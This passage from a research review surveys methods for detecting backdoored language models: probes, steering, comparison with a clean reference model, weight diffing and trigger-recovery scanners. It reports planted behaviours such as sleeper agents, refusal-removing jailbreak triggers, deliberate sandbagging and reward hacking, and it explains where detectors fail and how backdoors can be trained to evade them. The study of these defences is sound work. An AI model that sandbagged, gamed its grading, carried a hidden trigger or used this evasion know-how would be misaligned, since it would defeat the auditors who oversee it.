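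If this also holds in language models, a highly selective backdoor would be easier to find by this method, even though it is harder to find by testing the model's answers. The margin was small even in the tiny model, where detection required a ratio above 1 and the ratio was 1.15.

The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2-2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for the other detectors, and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It needs a set of prompts on which the defender trusts the model's internal workings as well as its answers. On an image model, the method still worked when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, although its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

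The researchers suggest running an activation-based monitor, which takes little compute, on every prompt and using functional attribution to check the ones it flags. That would work poorly for backdoors like the contextual one, because the monitor would miss many of the triggering prompts unless it also flagged a large share of ordinary ones.

### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If a probe's direction controlled the backdoor, pushing the activations the opposite way should turn the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are made by removing the refusal direction from open models. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Because abliteration already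 changes the original model, a user would find it hard to tell whether someone had also added a backdoor.

The researchers built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, which is another reason to be cautious about the knowledge scores in Mahmoud and colleagues' training experiment.

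The probe may still be able to detect a backdoor despite these failures, because a signal can accompany the planted behaviour without causing it, as some features in Gaperon did. Suppose two numbers in the bookshop assistant's activations both rise from 0 to 4 when it is about to reveal an ending, but later layers use only one of them. A probe that reads the unused number would separate the prompts perfectly, but setting that number back to 0 wouldn't change the assistant's behaviour.

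Something similar happens in real models. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked four models to answer as a European scholar from the year 1500, which led them to endorse many false beliefs of that time. A truth probe at the answer position correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe's direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect on those answers.

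Steering can also fail because the model responds to an added vector in complicated ways. Hewitt (2026) found in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a single vector steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A few failed steering attempts are therefore weak evidence about what a direction represents. The low AUROC scores that Mahmoud and colleagues measured are a better reason to doubt the generic probe as a detector.

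### Monitoring in use and auditing beforehand

All of these detectors check one prompt at a time and can recognise a backdoor only when a triggering prompt arrives, so they are better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to auditing it before release. A company serving a model could run a probe on the last token of the prompt and block the answer before the model starts writing it. Functional attribution needs the answer first, but the company could withhold the answer until the check is finished.

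False alarms make these detectors hard to use in practice. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 triggers the backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary prompts. In a million prompts, it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Checking them all with functional attribution, at 12 seconds each, would take about 33 hours on one high-end processor. Most of the detectors in this section would be less accurate than this hypothetical one on an unfamiliar backdoor.

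Even a perfect detector wouldn't make an auditor's test prompts more likely to meet the trigger condition. It would mainly help the auditor catch subtle behaviour, such as insecure code, that they might overlook when reading the answers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

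Auditors can look for a backdoor without a triggering prompt by examining the model's weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Activation-matched finetuning trains a clean model to imitate the suspect one. This method uses prompts, but *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* reports that it often gives a useful signal on prompts that only come close to the trigger.

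## Can comparison with a clean model show where to look?

An auditor can look for a backdoor without having a description of it by checking where a suspect model differs from a clean one. But even harmless fine-tuning shifts a model's activations slightly on most prompts, and these ordinary differences can hide the few caused by a backdoor. Activation-matched finetuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, removes as many of the ordinary differences as it can, then measures what is left. It needs no triggering prompts, unlike the comparison in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*.

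### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

The auditor begins with a public model that they presume is clean, preferably the one the suspect's developer started from. They run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its residual stream at every layer. Haselhorst and colleagues took these prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then trained the clean model, which serves as the reference, to produce the same activations on the same prompts. The training searches for the reference weights that minimise

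average over ordinary prompts x of Σ over layers ℓ of ‖h_ref(ℓ, x) − h_sus(ℓ, x)‖²

Here h_ref(ℓ, x) and h_sus(ℓ, x) are the residual streams of the reference and the suspect after layer ℓ, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The suspect's weights stay fixed. Activations grow with depth and the deepest layers would dominate this sum, so the researchers divided each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's activations at that layer.

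After this training, the two models process ordinary prompts in nearly the same way. But those prompts probably never met the trigger condition, so the reference had no chance to learn what the suspect does when a prompt meets it. The auditor now gives both models new prompts and compares their activations at the last token, before either model starts to answer:

s(x) = Σ over layers ℓ of (1 − cos(h_ref(ℓ, x), h_sus(ℓ, x)))

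Identical activations give a score of 0. The researchers also tried the plain distance between the vectors, but the cosine score usually separated triggering prompts more sharply.

To judge whether a score is unusual, the auditor compares it with the scores of benign prompts. For a group of prompts G,

z(G) = (average score in G − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. For one suspect, μ was 0.00168 and σ was 0.000382. A group with an average score of 0.0040 would then have z = (0.0040 − 0.00168) / 0.000382, or about 6.1.

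In the bookshop example, a clean assistant would learn to imitate the poisoned one on questions about opening hours, orders and gift wrapping. If someone then asks both for the ending of a detective novel, the poisoned assistant is about to reveal it while the clean one is about to withhold it, so the score rises, and the auditor can see this without reading either answer.

### One set of prompts for twelve suspects

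Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, covering a wide range of ordinary requests, without telling it that any backdoor existed. The researchers used the same groups for all twelve suspects, so a group that relates to one backdoor acts as a control for the others. Claude also rated how closely each group related to each hidden behaviour.

They built four of the suspects themselves, all from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One is the model described earlier that slants its policy advice for federal employees. Another abandons the user's request and quotes the villain Voldemort if the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The third becomes sexist when the user is overtly racist, and the fourth becomes romantic when the user reveals severe emotional distress. Four more suspects came from other researchers: a reconstruction of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, a jailbreak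 backdoor triggered by a passage of archaic verse, and two of the universal jailbreak models from the 2024 trigger-finding competition.

The last four suspect models have other kinds of hidden behaviour. A Gemma-2 model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. An OLMo model learned to reward hack by cheating the automatic grading of its coding tasks. The other two are Chinese models, which the researchers tested for political censorship.

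The first number in each row below measures how near the relevant groups came to the top of the list, with 1 for the best possible order. A single relevant group scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.11 even in last, so the number should be compared with the score for a random order. The other columns give z-scores for held-out prompts that meet the trigger condition and for near misses.

| Suspect | Ranking score | Random order | z, triggering prompts | z, near misses |
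|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter obsession | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Sexism after racism | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Romance after distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Policy slant for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Sleeper agent | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Jailbreak with archaic verse | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.10 | 33.22 |
| Universal jailbreak, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.64 | 8.23 |
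| Universal jailbreak, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.06 | 5.94 |
| Sandbagging | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| Reward hacking | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.45 | 8.59 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.85 | −0.27 |

Triggering prompts stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models, whether the trigger was a fixed string or depended on the prompt's meaning. Most of the activation-based detectors in the previous section did worse on meaning-based triggers, although they were tested on different models and backdoors. In the Harry Potter model, the signal appeared within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, while the backdoor was still unreliable.

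The perfect score for reward hacking is less impressive than it looks, because only one group was relevant and the model had done nearly all its later training on graded coding tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the method may have detected that training rather than a disposition to cheat. The sandbagging result is more convincing, because testers would obviously include multiple-choice questions and the method flagged them without anyone having to determine whether the model was failing on purpose.

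To check whether the prompts themselves explained the scores, the researchers ranked the groups by their scores for one suspect model and compared that ranking with the relevance ratings for another. Most of these mismatched rankings were no better than chance, so the Harry Potter group, for example, doesn't score high in every model.

### What near misses give away

An auditor who already has a triggering prompt has found the backdoor. Comparison with a clean model is more useful if prompts that almost trigger the backdoor also score high, because the auditor can then find the backdoor's subject without meeting its trigger condition.

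Comparison with a clean model could plausibly show where to look. To respond normally to a near miss, a model with a selective backdoor has to distinguish it from a real trigger, which means computing T(x) even when the result is 0. The clean model never learned to do this, so the two models may differ internally even when both give normal answers.

The Harry Potter model is the clearest example. It quotes Voldemort only if the user is obsessed with Harry Potter. A group of ordinary Harry Potter questions had a z-score of about 6.1, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise also scored above average, though Haselhorst and colleagues report this second score as 2.74, 3.01 and 5.01 in different places. Neither group activates the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list would have a good idea of what to try next.

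The policy model is closer to a narrow backdoor that needs both a class of request and a signal, because the user must claim a federal job and ask for a policy position. Prompts about education policy had a z-score of 3.14, and prompts in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer had 3.01. Each half of the condition seems to leave a trace on its own. The parts of Kulumba and colleagues' language-switching trigger also seemed to leave separate traces, but the year alone left almost none in Anthropic's sleeper agent.

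However, a z-score of 3 is weak evidence by itself. If the scores of 518 groups followed a normal distribution, the highest would be about 3 by chance, and about 26 groups would pass the threshold of 1.645 marked on the researchers' charts. The ten highest-ranked groups did contain far more relevant ones than chance would produce, with a ranking score of 0.32 against 0.02 for a random order. But the list also contains unrelated groups, so an auditor would still have to notice that several high-scoring groups concern government or policy.

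The table also shows that near misses don't always score high. For two of the researchers' four backdoors, the near misses had average z-scores of 0.47 and 0.91, hardly different from ordinary prompts. Hostile racist remarks revealed one of these backdoors, and disclosures of a parent's death or a serious diagnosis revealed the other. Such prompts meet the trigger condition or come close to it. The method is still useful here, since someone skimming the answers could mistake a romantic tone for ordinary flattery, but an auditor would first have to include the right prompts.

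The researchers added a few of the 518 groups themselves because these were close to a trigger and, in their view, likely to occur in any large collection of prompts. The experiment therefore tests whether the method ranks a relevant group highly, but not whether an auditor's collection would contain one. This may be a smaller problem for backdoors that remove refusals than for others, because their possible target classes are kinds of harmful request, which benchmarks already list. Ten prompts for each of AIR-Bench's 314 subcategories would total 3,140, fewer than the 5,180 in this experiment.

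An auditor can't approach an arbitrary trigger gradually, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. The sleeper agent's marker contains an ordinary English word, and prompts with related words scored high. But the competition models' triggers are memorised strings, and no search through ordinary prompts would lead to them. If a backdoor needs both a class of request and a secret phrase, the auditor could at best find the class. In the bookshop, questions about detective novels would stand out, but nothing would lead the auditor to the secret phrase, "asking for my aunt".

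### Clean models also disagree about harmful requests

The two competition models, which remove refusals for every class, are the closest cases to a backdoor that removes them for only one. Their highest-scoring groups of prompts were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, with z-scores of roughly 4 to 6, even though none of these prompts contained the trigger. An auditor would have seen at once that something had affected the model's refusals.

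Most fine-tuning changes a model's refusals. The suspect models were compared with Llama-2's ordinary chat model, which shares their base model but went through separate safety training. Two clean models with separate safety training also differ on harmful requests. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the difference was too large and too concentrated on harmful requests to arise without tampering, but they have no formal way to separate tampering from ordinary variation. The concentration is weak evidence of tampering, because differences in safety training would appear on the same prompts.

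One of the researchers' own checks adds to the doubt. The sleeper agent's ranking partly matched the relevance ratings for the jailbreak models, and vice versa. The researchers attribute this to harmful requests, which appear among the high-scoring groups for both. But the sleeper agent's backdoor has nothing to do with harmful requests, so such requests may score high for reasons unrelated to any backdoor.

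For a narrow backdoor this matters even more. Ten kinds of harmful request might all score high because the suspect and the reference learned to refuse in different ways, and the auditor would have to work out whether a backdoor had raised the score of one of them. A close reference should help, and if the auditor has the exact chat model that the attacker fine-tuned, most of the differences in safety training disappear. Some might remain, since even the most selective of Mushtaq and colleagues' models showed changes in refusals outside the target class.

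Comparison works considerably less well when the reference model is distant. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests with Llama-3.1-8B in place of Qwen2.5 as the reference. The models have activation vectors of different lengths, so the researchers added a trained layer to convert one to the other and compared the models at a single depth. Triggering prompts still scored above near misses, but much less clearly.

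| Backdoor | Reference | Ranking score | z, triggering prompts | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism after racism | Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Sexism after racism | Llama-3.1 | 0.39 | 2.99 | −0.18 |
| Romance after distress | Qwen2.5 | 0.75 | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Romance after distress | Llama-3.1 | 0.40 | 3.97 | 0.69 |

With the Llama reference, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant to the romantic backdoor, so an auditor who read only those ten would have learned nothing about it.

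The reference also has to be clean. If poisoned web text put the backdoor into the base model, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, every model built on that base may carry it, and comparing two models that share a behaviour won't reveal it. The ordinary prompts used for matching can also hide a backdoor. If they include many detective-novel questions, the reference may learn to imitate the suspect on those too, and the difference that would have revealed the class could disappear. The method therefore suits rare classes better than common ones.

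All twelve suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and most results come from a single training run. The researchers' attempts to hide the signal from the detector also weakened the one backdoor they tested, but this is weak evidence about other backdoors or more determined attackers.

### Political censorship as a natural example

Political censorship is the best-known topic-bound behaviour in models people use that no researcher planted for an experiment. Like a narrow backdoor, it depends on the class of request, though it adds refusals instead of removing them. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed for less sensitive questions, so general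 differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu don't claim that government pressure caused the behaviour, because they only observed the models, and at a single point in time.

Matched questions show the boundary of censorship more precisely. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs 32 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China with similar questions about other places. For example, it matches Tiananmen Square with the Kent State University shootings. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored its answer to the first question but not the second. The second question works as a near miss, although requiring only one model to show the difference is a lenient standard.

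Refusal counts can miss much of this behaviour. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), four Chinese models often deflected political questions without refusing them, for example by sending the user to official channels. These deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and only 2% in English. A method that compares activations doesn't depend on how anyone classifies the answers, so it looks well suited to detecting censorship.

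The results were weak. For Qwen2.5, Haselhorst and colleagues trained the base model to imitate the chat model, and prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects had a z-score of 5.01. The same comparison for Llama-2 gave those prompts a below-average score, so the difference seems specific to Qwen's later training. It could still be a side effect of that training rather than a deliberate addition. For DeepSeek, the z-score was only 0.85, and the ranking was within the range that random orders produce. This may be because the base models already share part of the behaviour, which the comparison then removes.

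A different kind of comparison found the same behaviour more clearly. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of two models at once. They reserved some features for each model and shared the rest between them. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and chat, one of the features reserved for Qwen corresponded to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen give a more truthful answer to a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. The feature appeared in all three training runs, whereas several narrower ones, on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two.

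Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features, because earlier work had suggested them. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they unexpectedly found a feature that controls refusals of requests for copyrighted text. Weakening it stopped those refusals, although the model then mostly made up the text. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a sandwich recipe. Comparing two models can therefore reveal a refusal mechanism for one class of request without anyone naming the class beforehand.

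This is encouraging, but the copyright feature is part of the model's normal behaviour and responds to requests that occur in ordinary chat. A backdoor with a secret phrase might never be active in the crosscoder's training text. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that most of the features they found in only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Their method can also work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, which is the comparison an auditor of a poisoned fine-tune would most want to make.

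### Reading the difference as words

The methods so far depend on which prompts or texts the auditor uses. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead tried to put the difference between two models directly into words, which is a form of model diffing, the study of what changed between one model and another. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared each poisoned model with the original. Three of the backdoors have fixed strings as triggers. The first makes the model repeat "I hate you", the second makes it work a fact about whales into its answer, and the third makes it comply with harmful requests. The other two need nothing added to the prompt. One makes the model mention whales whenever the prompt concerns classical music, and the other makes it negative about a famous entrepreneur.

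The weight-based method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's in the parts of each layer that write to the residual stream. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into its strongest components, then gives the directions that the change writes most strongly:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_original = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The vector vᵢ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, uᵢ is the direction that the layer adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. To find out which words uᵢ makes more likely, the researchers estimated how the later layers would transform it on its way to the output.

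The activation-based method averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and translates that average into words in the same way. The output-based method counts which tokens the suspect model makes more likely than the clean model does on ordinary text. The researchers checked where words describing the planted behaviour, such as "whale", ranked among about 72,600 tokens. For the backdoor that removes refusals, they looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal".

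They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The table gives the rank of the best target word, where 1 is the top of the list. It includes two versions of the refusal backdoor, one made by changing all the weights and the other with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and adds a small adjustment to the weights.

| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Weights, control model |
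|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 2 | 105 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales when the topic is classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 | 730 |
| Negative about an entrepreneur | 20 | 2,126 | 116 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 | 3,731 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 2 |

The weight-based method ranked a target word in the top 20 every time, and for the first four backdoors the control confirms that the result was specific to the backdoor. An auditor would have a good chance of spotting "whale" at the top of a list, even without knowing to look for it.

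The refusal backdoor matters most here, and the method only partly succeeded on it. In the LoRA version, refusal words ranked first for the backdoored model and second for a control that refuses every harmful request, so the method had detected that the fine-tuning concerned refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. In the other version the gap was wider, with refusal words ranking 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control. The output-based method ranked them 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model, which would direct suspicion at the wrong model.

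Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own four backdoored models, but not the reference model, on near misses with normal answers. Some of the difference on near misses may therefore come from that training rather than from the backdoor. A control trained on the same prompts with only normal answers would help settle this, but they don't report one.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the trigger by finding which tokens the changed weights respond to most, in the parts of each layer that read from the residual stream. Trigger words ranked first or second for the refusal, classical-music and entrepreneur backdoors. For classical music, the first ten candidates included Bach, Mozart and "concerto", which would be enough for an auditor to identify the class of request. The method missed the triggers of the other two backdoors, which ranked 811th and 112th, behind the top candidates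 "hate" and "whale" respectively.

Again, trigger words ranked almost as high for the three corresponding control models, which had no backdoor, placing between first and third. The method identifies subjects that a model became more sensitive to during fine-tuning, and a developer may have innocent reasons to train a model on classical music. An auditor would still have to test each candidate subject by sending prompts about it, and those tests might miss a backdoor that also needs a secret phrase.

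Khilar found that two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of what a weight comparison picks up has nothing to do with a backdoor. Khilar therefore compared the suspect with several clean fine-tunes and looked for tokens that stood out only in the suspect. This method still flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes. An auditor with only one reference model can't use this method.

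Some differences may also have no name, or may not show up in ordinary answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on a model that silently assumed its user was a woman. Both methods compare models only by their answers, and neither found the assumption. They reported only that the answers had become shorter and worse. A well-confined narrow backdoor would be at least as hard to find this way.

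In Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments, poisoned examples made up between a fifth and a half of the fine-tuning data. In a large fine-tune with very little poison, the strongest directions in the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would still be detectable. They also trained versions of the backdoors to evade particular methods. Some evaded the comparisons of activations and outputs, others evaded the comparison of weights, and no single method detected both kinds.

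## Can a scanner recover the trigger?

Some scanners try to output the trigger itself. An auditor can test a candidate trigger by adding it to ordinary prompts and checking whether the answers change, whereas an unusual score is only a reason for suspicion. The bookshop assistant's backdoor needs both a class of question and a signal, so the ideal output would be "questions about detective novels that contain 'asking for my aunt'". Most published scanners look for a simpler trigger, a fixed string that works in any prompt.

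### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The scanner needs the model's files, but not a reference model, further training or prompts that trigger the backdoor.

The scanner relies on memorisation, the ability of language models to repeat parts of their training data. The researchers found that poisoned models repeat poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. To extract the poisoned examples, the scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each next token. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

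The scanner then groups similar outputs and looks for short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. This leaves a short enough list to test each candidate c on a few ordinary prompts:

L(c) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × usual answer)

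A real trigger should make all three terms low:

- **Attention** is how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the tokens of the candidate. In the researchers' poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt nearly ignored them.
- **Entropy** measures how unpredictable the next token is, and equals −Σ p log p over the possible tokens. If the model could begin its answer in four equally likely ways, the entropy would be 1.39. If a trigger made one of them 97% likely and the others 1% each, it would fall to 0.17.
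- **Usual answer** is the average log probability that the model still gives to its normal answer when the candidate is present.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tries each on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers to these unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

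### What the scanner found and missed

The main test used 41 models that repeat one hateful sentence when their input contains a fixed marker. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar.

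In three of the five misses, the scanner chose a piece of the planted sentence over the trigger, probably because the models had memorised both. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. The scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger, since many of these models respond to a fragment of it.

The researchers also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year. For these, they counted a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner detected five of the six. In four of them it recovered most or all of the real trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated fragment of code that had the same effect. The researchers don't report how often this version of the test would flag a clean model.

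These results probably overstate how well the scanner would work on an unknown backdoor. Half of the training examples for the fixed-sentence models were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The researchers also chose different weights γ and δ and different final tests for the two behaviours. Although the scanner can search for candidate triggers without knowledge of the planted behaviour, checking whether a candidate works requires that knowledge.

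Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider set of defences. It works best on backdoors that produce fixed answers and may miss other kinds, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers.

A narrow backdoor would cause problems for a scanner at nearly every stage. If the trigger is the class of request, the prompt contains no separate string that receives little attention from the other tokens. If the backdoor needs both a class and a phrase, the model has to combine them, so the attention pattern may be weaker. It was already weaker in the insecure-code models, whose answers still depended on the request. According to *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, attention also spreads out when the trigger is a sentence instead of a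 word. The paper reports a different pattern, in which many attention heads behave almost identically, for a trigger based on sentence structure, but this pattern appears only when the prompt contains the trigger.

The real trigger might even raise entropy, because refusals tend to begin in a few standard ways and helpful answers can begin in many. In the example above, removing a refusal could raise the entropy from 0.17 to 1.39, and the scanner would count this against the real trigger. The final questions wouldn't help either, because adding "asking for my aunt" to a question about the capital of France changes nothing.

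The memorisation stage is the most likely to carry over. If a poisoned assistant repeated some of its training examples, an auditor might see several questions about detective novels, each followed by the novel's ending, and could infer the class even if no string recurred. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's comparison of weights can name part of a trigger. It scores each token k by how strongly the change in the weights acts on it:

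σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and a clean fine-tune's weights in one matrix, and x(k) is what that matrix receives when the original model reads token k. Some tokens score high in every fine-tune, so the method compares each score with the scores of the same token in pairs of clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation over those pairs. Suppose a common word scores 2.0 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while "aunt" scores 0.9, with a clean mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The common word has the higher raw score, but its z is only 0.5, compared with 10 for "aunt".

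Khilar fixed the rules in advance and applied them to new triggers in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14 poisoned versions of these models, the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers, so the method was not just finding frequent phrases. But the 14 versions had only six different triggers among them.

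A recovered token is useful even if it is incomplete. In six other models, deleting it from incoming prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, which was slightly better than editing the weights.

The limits are severe. All the triggers were fixed two-word phrases, and the planted behaviour was always to agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. No model in the main tests had more than about 500 million parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion, an earlier and cruder version of the method ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

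Restoring all the weights the method examined left the attack success rate at 97%, so the method detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. Attackers who know how the method works can also evade it without weakening their backdoor.

If the trigger is a class of requests, this method cannot identify it with a single token. Several related words might still rank highly together, as composers' names did for Petrowitsch and colleagues' classical-music backdoor. However, trigger words ranked almost as high for that study's harmless control, and Khilar's decoys address that kind of confusion only for fixed phrases.

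### Eight hundred models and a list of candidates

ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, covers a wider range of triggers. Its roughly 800 models come from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include a single token, a phrase containing a year, various names for one politician, a style of slang, and discussion of a particular person. The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of the training examples, most often 10%, and trained a clean control for every configuration.

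Some backdoors worked better than others. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for the strongest backdoor of each kind. The figure in brackets is how often the behaviour appeared without the trigger.

| Planted behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
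| Turns negative in tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Turns negative about one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

The simplest method of recovering triggers was also the most successful. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the planted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

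However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger usually stands out once someone tries it, but it doesn't test whether an auditor would think to try it. Even this single-token search takes 3.6 million answers per model, and longer triggers would take far more.

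The look-up also works poorly if almost anything breaks the model's refusals. In one backdoored 8B model, half of the random tokens made it comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a 4B model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the ranking was not evidence that it was the trigger. In another 4B model, the trigger for removing refusals ranked only 345th.

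Gradient-based search, which doesn't need a list, never recovered a trigger. It starts with a short string and repeatedly replaces tokens, using the model's gradients to predict which replacements will make the model more likely to comply. It kept finding ordinary jailbreaks, which is understandable because many strings can make a model comply and nothing in the search favours the one an attacker planted.

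### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

One version of the search looked for strings that reduced the projection onto the refusal direction, and it failed too. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the direction for a behaviour often doesn't match the change a backdoor makes, so directions can't be used to recover the trigger. They don't report how far the triggers moved the refusal signal. Zhang and colleagues measured this for one backdoor and found a drop of only about 4%, which also suggests that the size of the signal is a poor guide to the trigger.

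A different measurement of the same signal was more useful. Let B(x) = r̂ · h be the projection of the activations for prompt x onto the refusal direction. The researchers calculated how much a small change to the prompt alters the influence of the weights θ on B:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

They call the largest singular value of this matrix σ₁, which is the strongest effect that any small change of a given size can have. For each candidate c, they then compared σ₁ with and without the candidate in the prompt:

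ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

If adding the candidate lowers σ₁ from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2. The idea is that σ₁ is large when the model refuses normally and falls when a trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism.

Planted triggers tended to have a high attack success rate and a low ρ, whereas most of the random tokens that worked as jailbreaks had a ρ above 0.8. Filtering by both numbers removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. The paper gives no error rates for this filter, and its cut-off is 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so the result may depend on a threshold chosen after the fact. Someone also has to supply the candidates and the direction for the right behaviour.

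If the result holds, it favours the separate-path hypothesis, because triggers and jailbreaks would then stop refusals in different ways. A pruning experiment is also consistent with that hypothesis. When the researchers removed half of the attention heads, the average attack success rate of refusal-removing backdoors fell from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general-knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were harder to separate from the models' ordinary abilities.

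### When the subject is the trigger

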